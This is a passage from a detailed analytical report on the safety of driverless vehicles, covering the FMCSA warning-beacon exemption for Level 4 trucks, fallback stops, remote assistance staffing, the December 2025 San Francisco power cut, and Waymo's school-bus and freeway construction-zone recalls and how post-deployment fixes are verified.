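Aurora challenged the refusal in court, then dropped the case in 2025 after it obtained a temporary waiver. The first three-month waiver began on 10 October 2025, according to FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025), and the last was due to run until 9 October 2026. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's summary in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026), Aurora reported that 34 trucks had travelled over 500,000 miles during the first waiver, with no beacon faults and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on.

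Despite the high mileage, the beacons were on for less than 10 hours in total. By the rule of three, 10 hours without a crash rules out only a rate above about one crash every 3.3 hours of use. This record shows that the lamps work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether other drivers are as safe with beacons as with triangles.

The agency nevertheless granted the exemption, which took effect on 7 October 2026 and runs for five years. It covers Aurora and any other operator of Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists them. The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and must switch on within five minutes of a stop, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on. Operators have five days to report any crash involving required use of the beacons, and they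 must also submit annual reports.

The agency conceded that a beacon might not work properly on a truck lying on its side. It replied that triangles can also fail and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). This was a lower standard of evidence than in 2024, when the agency required applicants to show that beacons were as safe as triangles. The crash reports may eventually provide that evidence, but only after beacons are in wide use.

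A freight driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. He argues that they expose him to stopped trucks without the required triangles. The agency answered that his fear of a crash was speculative. The court refused to suspend the waiver on 5 October, and he asked it to reconsider the same day. Land Line had reported no ruling by 9 October, when the exemption appeared in the Federal Register.

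### Fallback in the UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations prepared a regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. The text uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal" because a vehicle stopped on a shoulder has reduced its risk but may not have minimized it. In May, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

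The regulation sets requirements for normal driving, critical situations and failures. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as the forum's minutes on GlobalAutoRegs explain. A manufacturer has to test the fallback response sufficiently, but the regulation doesn't specify how many tests are enough. Guidance proposed by the European Commission encourages the manufacturer to justify which scenarios it chose and how many, and drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size.

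This flexibility suits a requirement that has to cover both a slow shuttle and a highway truck, but it also allows a manufacturer to test mostly the stops it expects to go well. Under another Commission proposal, assessors could run their own tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the ODD are especially valuable because they show whether the vehicle recognises that it should not be driving there.

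A British proposal deals with vehicles that must obey police officers and other people directing traffic. Their instructions may include pulling over, stopping after a collision or moving out of the way. The manufacturer could meet this requirement by intervening remotely or letting the officer drive.

Some automated features can hand control to a person, whom the regulation calls the fallback user. The drafters deleted an explanation of one fallback clause because they had not fully explored how the response would differ between the regulation's two types of feature. They left that work for the next phase.

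### Whether stopping is a safe default

Stopping is a good default because a stationary vehicle can't run into anyone, and the software has to process much less about its surroundings to stop than to drive on. Stopping also gives people time to work out what has happened. On a quiet city street, where following traffic is slow, it is usually the best response when the software can't interpret a situation.

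The argument for stopping is weaker where the surroundings remain dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in rising floodwater is not in a safe state, even if it braked smoothly. The software can use the map to avoid stopping in some of these places, such as crossings and tunnels, but a map doesn't show where water is rising. Mine operators have more control because they can also halt the traffic behind a stopped truck.

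Unnecessary stops also add risk. In the illustrative calculation, a developer could raise recognition from 99% to 99.9% by making the software more sensitive. Suppose this also caused one false alarm every 1,000 miles, and one in 5,000 stops led to harm. False alarms alone would cause harm once every 5 million miles, and the overall rate of harm would rise from about once every 8.3 million miles to once every 4.3 million. The more sensitive software would be safer only if false alarms occurred less than about once every 2,200 miles.

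This calculation also treats each stop as a separate event. One stopped car seldom blocks a fire engine's only route, but hundreds stopping at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, could. An operator that has tested stops only one car at a time has no evidence about the harm from stopping a whole fleet.

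## Help and intervention by human operators

When a driverless vehicle stops because its software can't interpret the road, a person often has to get it moving again. The fifth premise of the safety argument is that people can help in time. How much time they have depends on their job, and news reports tend to use "operator" for several very different jobs.

### Five kinds of human help

A person at a distance can either advise the ADS (*remote assistance*) or drive the vehicle (*remote driving*). *Fleet supervision* means managing many vehicles at once, for example by suspending service before a storm. In *roadside recovery*, a company crew, a tow-truck driver or a firefighter goes to the vehicle and moves it. A *safety driver* sits in the vehicle, watches the ADS and takes over when it makes a mistake.

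| Kind of help | Who controls the vehicle | How soon the person must act | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The ADS | Within seconds or minutes, if the vehicle is waiting somewhere safe | The vehicle continues alone or pulls over |
| Remote driving | The distant person | Within a fraction of a second | The vehicle has to stop by itself |
| Fleet supervision | The ADS, while staff decide which vehicles run and where | Within minutes or hours | Vehicles may miss an order to leave an area |
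| Roadside recovery | The person at the vehicle | Before the stopped vehicle does harm, which may be minutes | The crew may have to tow a vehicle that nobody can release remotely |
| Safety driver | The ADS, until the driver takes over | Often within one or two seconds | The driver can still act, being on board |

Some tools fall between these categories. Waymo has one for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

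German law defines a role that combines remote assistance with some fleet supervision. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, every driverless vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate it and can approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger traffic and the vehicle's data are good enough to judge the situation. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The supervisor does not drive, so the vehicle itself must still handle anything that needs a quick reaction.

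### What companies have disclosed

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote staff. The day after he sent the letters, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work overseas.

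Waymo gave the most detailed staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A US-based Event Response Team deals with collisions, police and towing. At the same ratio, Waymo would need about 187 agents on duty for the 8,000 cars it reportedly planned to have by the end of 2026. The company expects to need fewer agents per car, because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

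The table gives a rough comparison based on the replies to Markey and the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delays are the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive remotely? | Signal delay | Training or working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
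| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms | Regular drug tests |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Typically 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2-mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Recertification every six months |
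| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst | Extra training when tools or service areas change |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous when the delay reaches 300 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 10 mph travels 4.4 feet.

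Markey's office also criticises Waymo because signals take longer to reach its overseas staff. But in remote assistance, an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference, especially if the car has already stopped, since an exchange takes "a matter of seconds" according to Waymo. The office's objection to agents who hold only a Philippine driving licence is stronger, because road rules differ between countries. Waymo answers that it trains these agents on local US rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

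None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026. That drop doesn't show that the total number of interactions fell, because other kinds of request could have increased.

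Waymo also paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance programme in 2025 against an industry guide to good practice. The auditors spent several days at one of the sites. An audit of this kind can confirm that a company trains its staff as it claims, but a different test is needed to show whether it has enough staff for the worst day of the year.

### The San Francisco power cut

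On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally request a confirmation check before it crosses. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

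Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waited for an answer at junctions and in traffic lanes. The delays added to the congestion, which made the junctions harder to cross.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with a state regulator, gives the fullest account of the consequences. It relays Waymo's figures, which show that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once.

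In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on, which left up to 64 cars for people to retrieve. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and the city believes this is an undercount because crews had more urgent work than filling in reports.

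Three stopped cars directly hindered the fire department:

- At the substation fire itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire engines.
- A disabled car blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Another car fully blocked a street near a building fire and held up a fire crew. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first sent companies a message to avoid the area.

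Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo later attributed the slow answers to the same surge of requests. The power cut therefore stopped the cars and also occupied the staff the city needed to reach about them.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters set out for the substation. It told the cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. Cars remained on the streets after the suspension, and the city received the most complaints between 6 and 8 p.m. Stopped Waymo cars also obstructed public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

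SFMTA acknowledges that it can't tell from its records how much harm the stopped cars caused and how much the outage caused. Most of the day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo. But there had been an earlier warning during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view. But Waymo had designed the software to request confirmation, and nobody had adjusted that rule as the fleet grew. If a safety case treats the car and the support centre separately, assessors could find both adequate and miss the problem.

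### A queue with one cause

A support centre with plenty of staff can fail within minutes, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a company has 30 agents on duty and 300 cars in an area where the traffic lights have failed. Each car needs a new check three minutes after its last one, and each check takes an agent one minute.

If an agent were always free, each car would complete a cycle in four minutes, three of driving and one for the check. The fleet would then generate 75 requests a minute (300 / 4), but 30 agents can handle only 30. The agents therefore need ten minutes to get through all 300 cars. In general, if N is the number of cars, k the number of agents, s the length of a check and d the driving time between checks, the cycle takes:

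C = max(d + s, N × s / k)

Here C is 10 minutes. Each car drives for three minutes, spends one in the check and waits for six. At any moment, about 90 cars are moving, 30 are in contact with an agent and 180 are waiting in the queue.

On an ordinary day, the same 30 agents would seem like too many. If each car needed a check about once an hour, the fleet would make about five requests a minute. If those requests were independent, all the agents would be busy at once less than one trillionth of the time. A company that planned staffing from ordinary days would see no reason to hire more agents, because its records would include no day when every car needed help for the same reason.

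The formula also allows a comparison of remedies:

| Change | Length of cycle | Time spent waiting | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 210 |
| Twice as many agents | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 120 |
| Checks take half as long | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 120 |
| Cars need checks half as often | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 120 |
| Half the cars leave the area | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 60 |

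Removing cars leaves the fewest standing still, but it is slow because the cars have to cross the same dark junctions to get out. Cars can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of robotaxis in San Francisco. Staff who treat each request as a separate problem may clear a car to move while the request from the car blocking it is further down the queue. The calculation leaves out this blocking, so it probably understates the delay.

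Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and says it will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. This rule is sensible if it takes effect early, because withdrawing cars from the booking app after a backlog has formed prevents new trips but does not help the cars already stuck.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented example, the queue would disappear only if cars needed checks a third as often.

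Dropping the checks could let through mistakes that agents would have caught. If the software made an unsafe choice at 1 in 1,000 dark junctions and agents had been catching all of these, 7,000 unconfirmed crossings would include about seven unsafe ones. If agents had almost never changed the car's decision, dropping the checks would add almost no risk. Waymo has the records to show how often agents changed the decision, but it treats the share of requests that alter a car's plan as confidential.

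Waymo also said it would revise its emergency procedures and train more first responders, beyond the 25,000 it had already trained. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives described better training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. They said the company had improved its ability to add staff in a major incident but did not say how many it could add. They would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended.

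A 2024 California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. This gives operators a specific requirement to address in a safety case, but they have to show that they can meet it on a day like 20 December, because on most days a few people could easily answer in time.

San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans in exercises with the city. An exercise could reveal, before a disaster, that cars and emergency callers share a queue. Even a single car can obstruct an emergency response. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, KQED reported.

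### When the person gives the wrong answer

An agent may respond quickly and still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an error in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

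The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, three of them before the car sent its question. Nobody was hurt.

The mistake happened after Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The most common complaints about remote assistance, that agents work overseas and that signals are delayed, don't fit this case well. The agent was in the United States, and the car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

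Companies often answer worries about human error by saying that the vehicle can reject bad advice. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when the car's sensors can check the advice. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, for example, the sensors can detect the conflict, and Waymo has published a video of a car waiting in such a case. In Austin, the software asked the agent about a fact it had been unable to establish with enough confidence, so it had no independent way to check the answer.

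Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus signals are active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to:

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

If agents were right only 90% of the time, it would be 21%. Whether even 2% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Waiting another half-minute behind a stop arm does almost no harm, while driving past could kill a child. So the company could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. A second opinion helps less if both agents look at the same unclear image, because they may make the same mistake.

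Waymo says it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This addresses carelessness but would not help if the question was ambiguous or the picture poor, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Waymo also measures how correctly and how quickly agents answer. These two measures can conflict, especially when a backlog pressures agents to answer faster.

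### The limits of watching

A safety driver can see the road directly and act without a radio link, but may not be watching when the software fails. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip and looked up too late.

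The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

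Better software makes it harder for safety drivers to stay alert, because they have to intervene less often. If the ADS needs a rescue once every 10,000 miles and the car averages 25 mph, a safety driver waits 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between rescues. Throughout that time, the driver has to watch for a problem that lasts two seconds.

More recent evidence comes from Avride, which offers rides through Uber's app in Dallas with a safety driver on board. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes an investigation, opened in May, into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. In each crash, the ADS was driving with a person in the driver's seat. One person reported a minor injury. According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), the crash reports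 mention the safety driver trying to intervene in only one case.

When a safety driver takes over successfully, there is usually no crash to report, so crash reports contain mostly the failures. They therefore do not show that safety drivers fail 15 times out of 16. To estimate how often the drivers succeed, Avride would also need to count the takeovers that prevented a crash.

Avride attributes many of the failures to lack of time. In August it recalled the software on 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company said its cars could veer or merge so suddenly that the person on board had "inadequate time to intervene". The software could make these wrong moves "with high confidence", so the driver might have had no warning.

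The geometry of a lane change makes this plausible. Two cars 6.5 feet wide, centred in adjacent 12-foot lanes, are 5.5 feet apart. A car that drifts sideways at 3 feet per second closes the gap in 1.8 seconds, and one that swerves at 6 feet per second closes it in 0.9 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can barely correct the drift and can't correct the swerve. The driver also has to realise that the move is wrong, which is hard because many correct lane changes begin the same way.

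Lack of time explains the other crashes less well. One Avride car hit a dumpster, according to KERA News. A stationary object is often visible for several seconds, which should give an attentive person enough time to brake. These crashes may have more in common with the Tempe crash, although a safety driver may also wait too long because the car usually brakes by itself at the last moment.

Avride dealt with the sudden moves mainly by restricting what the software could do. Updates released between January and March 2026 limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the system detected a possible conflict. A later update warns the safety driver of a collision. The restrictions are likely to help more than the warning, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond cannot react in time to a warning given one second before impact.

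### Which hazards leave enough time

Remote assistance works best when the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe and can stay there. An agent can look at a closed road, a badly parked lorry or a confusing set of cones and suggest a way round. Aurora (2026) requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers their requests for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. A late answer then delays the truck but does not put anyone in danger, at least while few trucks are waiting.

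Fleet supervisors can also handle hazards that develop slowly. Waymo, for example, had hours to act when it closed its Bay Area service early, before the storms of 23 November 2026. A power cut gives less notice, but supervisors can still act within minutes if they have agreed in advance on the queue length at which they will withdraw cars.

After a collision, a person can call an ambulance and check whether it is safe to move the car. When a Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car stayed in its lane until then. Waymo told Congress, however, that its software is meant to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from an agent. In the Cruise collision of 2023, pulling over injured the trapped woman further. Waymo's safety case would have to explain when the software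 may move the car without waiting for an agent.

No remote agent could have prevented the Santa Monica collision. Even if an agent had answered within five seconds, a car at 17 mph would have travelled about 125 feet by then. When a child runs out, a vehicle swerves or debris falls from a truck, the ADS has to respond without remote help. A safety driver might prevent some of these crashes but would often react too late.

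Remote assistance also cannot help when the software makes a mistake without detecting it, because agents at Waymo and most other companies respond to requests and do not watch each car. In the illustrative calculation for fallback, unrecognised situations caused about 83% of the harm. Even perfect remote help could remove only the remaining 17%, increasing the average distance between harmful events from 8.3 million miles to 10 million.

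## Finding and fixing failures after deployment

When a driverless car makes a mistake without detecting it, the operator may learn of it only later, from a recording, a complaint or a traffic citation. The sixth premise of the safety argument is that the operator then finds the cause and removes it before the same mistake does much harm. A company depends on this premise whenever it releases a vehicle knowing that some hazards remain undiscovered.

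### From an incident to a tested repair

A full correction has seven steps:

1. Detect the event, through the car's own recordings or through reports from passengers, police or bystanders.
2. Find the cause, including the reason why nobody caught the fault before release.
3. Limit operations, so that cars stay away from the situation while the fault remains.
4. Change the software.
5. Test for regressions, which are things that worked before the change and no longer work after it.
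6. Release the new version, usually to a few cars first.
7. Check in service that the failure has stopped.

A company can limit operations before it knows the cause of a failure. Keeping the cars away from the situation in which it occurred gives engineers time to test. If the cars kept driving as before, every extra week of testing would be another week of exposure to the fault, so engineers would be under pressure to test less.

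In the United States, much of this work becomes public when a manufacturer files a *software recall* with NHTSA to formally correct a safety defect through a software update. Waymo owns its cars, so no customer has to take one to a dealer. A company that files a recall admits that a defect exists, but the filing doesn't show that the company has fixed it. Waymo filed one recall in 2025 three weeks after updating the last affected car, and another in 2026 before many of its cars had the new software. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a *recall query*, an investigation into the recall.

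### Safety performance indicators

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement, taken during operation and compared with a threshold, that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. For example, Loba and colleagues propose to monitor how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow, because their claim that the truck assesses snowfall correctly depends on it. The number of rides per week is not a safety performance indicator, because no value of it would show that a safety claim is false.

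One useful indicator for a robotaxi company would be the number of illegal passes per 100,000 encounters with stopped school buses. It tests the claim that a car stays stopped for as long as the bus's signals are active. This is a *lagging* indicator, since it rises only after a car does something dangerous. A *leading* indicator, such as the share of planned freeway closures that staff enter on the fleet's map before the first car arrives, gives earlier warning. If that share falls, the claim that staff know about roadworks in advance becomes doubtful, even if no car has yet driven into a closed lane.

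Under UL 4600, a breached indicator counts as evidence against the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The operator should reopen that claim and every claim that relies on it, then find out whether the fault lies in the vehicle, the evidence or the reasoning. Until then, it can't keep citing the old test results as proof of the claim.

One or two events may be enough to breach an indicator. Suppose the threshold is one illegal pass per 100,000 encounters with stopped buses, and the fleet has 2,000 such encounters a week. If the true rate were no higher than the threshold, the chance of at least one illegal pass in a given week would be at most 2%, and the chance of two or more in four weeks would be at most about 0.3%. An operator that waited for a dozen cases would wait long after the claim that the fleet meets the threshold had become hard to believe.

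### School buses

The school-bus failures began with a software update that Waymo released in August 2025 and that most of the fleet had by mid-September. The update introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. An older feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

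This was a regression, because the older feature caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. Engineers who tested each part separately might have found nothing wrong with either. To catch the fault, they would have needed a test in which a car waits beside a stopped bus until the children have crossed and the arm has retracted. Waymo does not explain in its filing why its pre-release tests missed the fault.

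Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. No citation followed, but a news report prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped on the same date, then drove round the front of a bus close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already.

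Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo sent it to the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known case, and at two million miles a week the fleet had driven about 16 million miles. The chronology in Waymo's filing includes no restriction on driving near schools during that time.

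By 24 November the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and had asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off hours. Topka (2025) asked Waymo in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or planned to.

Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. A delayed update can't explain a violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, because every affected car had received the new software two weeks earlier.

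The day after that violation, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. The 10 December filing covers 3,067 driving systems. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It named the November update as the remedy, so the recall made no further changes to the cars.

### One violation with several causes

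To stay behind a school bus's stop arm, a car has to detect the bus, recognise that the signals are active, stop, and remain stopped until the signals end. If the car asks an agent for help, the agent has to answer correctly. The November update dealt with one way a car could fail to remain stopped.

The car that passed a bus on 12 January 2026 failed differently, because it had stopped and then followed a remote agent's wrong answer. NTSB is still investigating that incident and another two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. The update may therefore have worked as Waymo intended without ending the violations. Some of the autumn violations may also have had another cause. Austin alone had documented 19 passes, while Waymo traced only 12 citations to the fault, although some of the other passes may not have led to a citation.

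An operator that closes a claim after correcting one cause can easily miss others. The indicator for illegal passes would have shown that other causes remained, because it counts every illegal pass, whatever the reason. The evidence after 17 November was a reason to keep the claim open.

Nearly a year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had come after the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The agency wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

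Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the first update could have left several causes in place and later updates could have removed them by the spring. If so, the fleet has behaved well recently, but Waymo was wrong about the first update for at least some weeks, while children were still crossing in front of its cars.

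### How many clean encounters are enough

The strength of Waymo's reply depends on how many school buses its cars have met since March and how reliably an illegal pass leads to a citation. In January its chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). At that rate, even allowing for the summer holidays, its cars would have had tens of thousands of encounters since March, which is substantial evidence of improvement.

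A shorter trial would have given much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 1,000 encounters without an illegal pass are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about six illegal passes a week for a fleet that meets 2,000 buses a week.

The original fault was rarer than that. If the fleet met 2,000 buses a week in the autumn of 2025, it had about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, or about one citation per 1,200 encounters. Even if Waymo had changed nothing, the chance of a run of 1,000 encounters without a citation would have been more than 40%. A company that treated such a run as proof of repair would often declare an unrepaired fault fixed.

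Citations also undercount violations, because somebody has to see or record each one. The first known case in Waymo's filing led to no citation. Some of Austin's buses have cameras that film cars passing the stop arm, but when a Waymo car passes a bus without one, the only record may be the car's own. Waymo could resolve much of the doubt by using its sensor recordings to publish how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed. The recordings would need independent checks, since a car that failed to recognise a bus might not log the encounter.

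### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars have since driven into closed lanes at least 24 times.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
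| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software and filed a recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8, apparently including 3 near Burlingame on 5 November | Changed the conditions for freeway driving to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving in every market after California's order of 11 November |

The spring incidents had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps and entered planned construction zones, so better information about closures could have kept them away. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from the open one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding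 other freeway hazards, or both.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the highway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, before it knew the causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and a week later decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. Waymo described the remedy in an amended filing dated 2 July, which NHTSA published. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

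Waymo began updating cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. The return may have been gradual, since Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, did not report it until 29 July. In September, Waymo extended freeway service to Austin.

The failures then resumed, or became visible again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the company's later account of eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that the last three came only three days after Waymo had narrowed its operations to reduce exposure to closed lanes. The restriction had therefore failed to keep cars out of closed lanes.

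A different incident on 6 November attracted the most attention. California Highway Patrol vehicles were slowing all traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to get past them, briefly using the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. A spokesman for the department stresses in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

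### The causes behind the causes

The school-bus and construction-zone filings both describe software that ranked reasonable aims in the wrong order. At the bus, it prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. On the freeway, it sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane. A similar error may have occurred when a car slowed for floodwater but did not stop.

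Engineers can correct one such ranking without finding the next faulty one. If the software weighs 20 aims against each other, there are 190 pairs, and the right order within each pair may depend on the situation. A deeper investigation would examine how Waymo checks these rankings in general, and why a change to prediction could alter a ranking that had worked.

The June remedy may also have been too closely tied to the incidents that prompted it. Its improved response to emergency vehicles applied only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were creating a moving roadblock, and the published accounts mention no roadworks there. If there were none, the improved response would not have applied, even though the car needed to act in much the same way, by following the officers' directions instead of driving around them.

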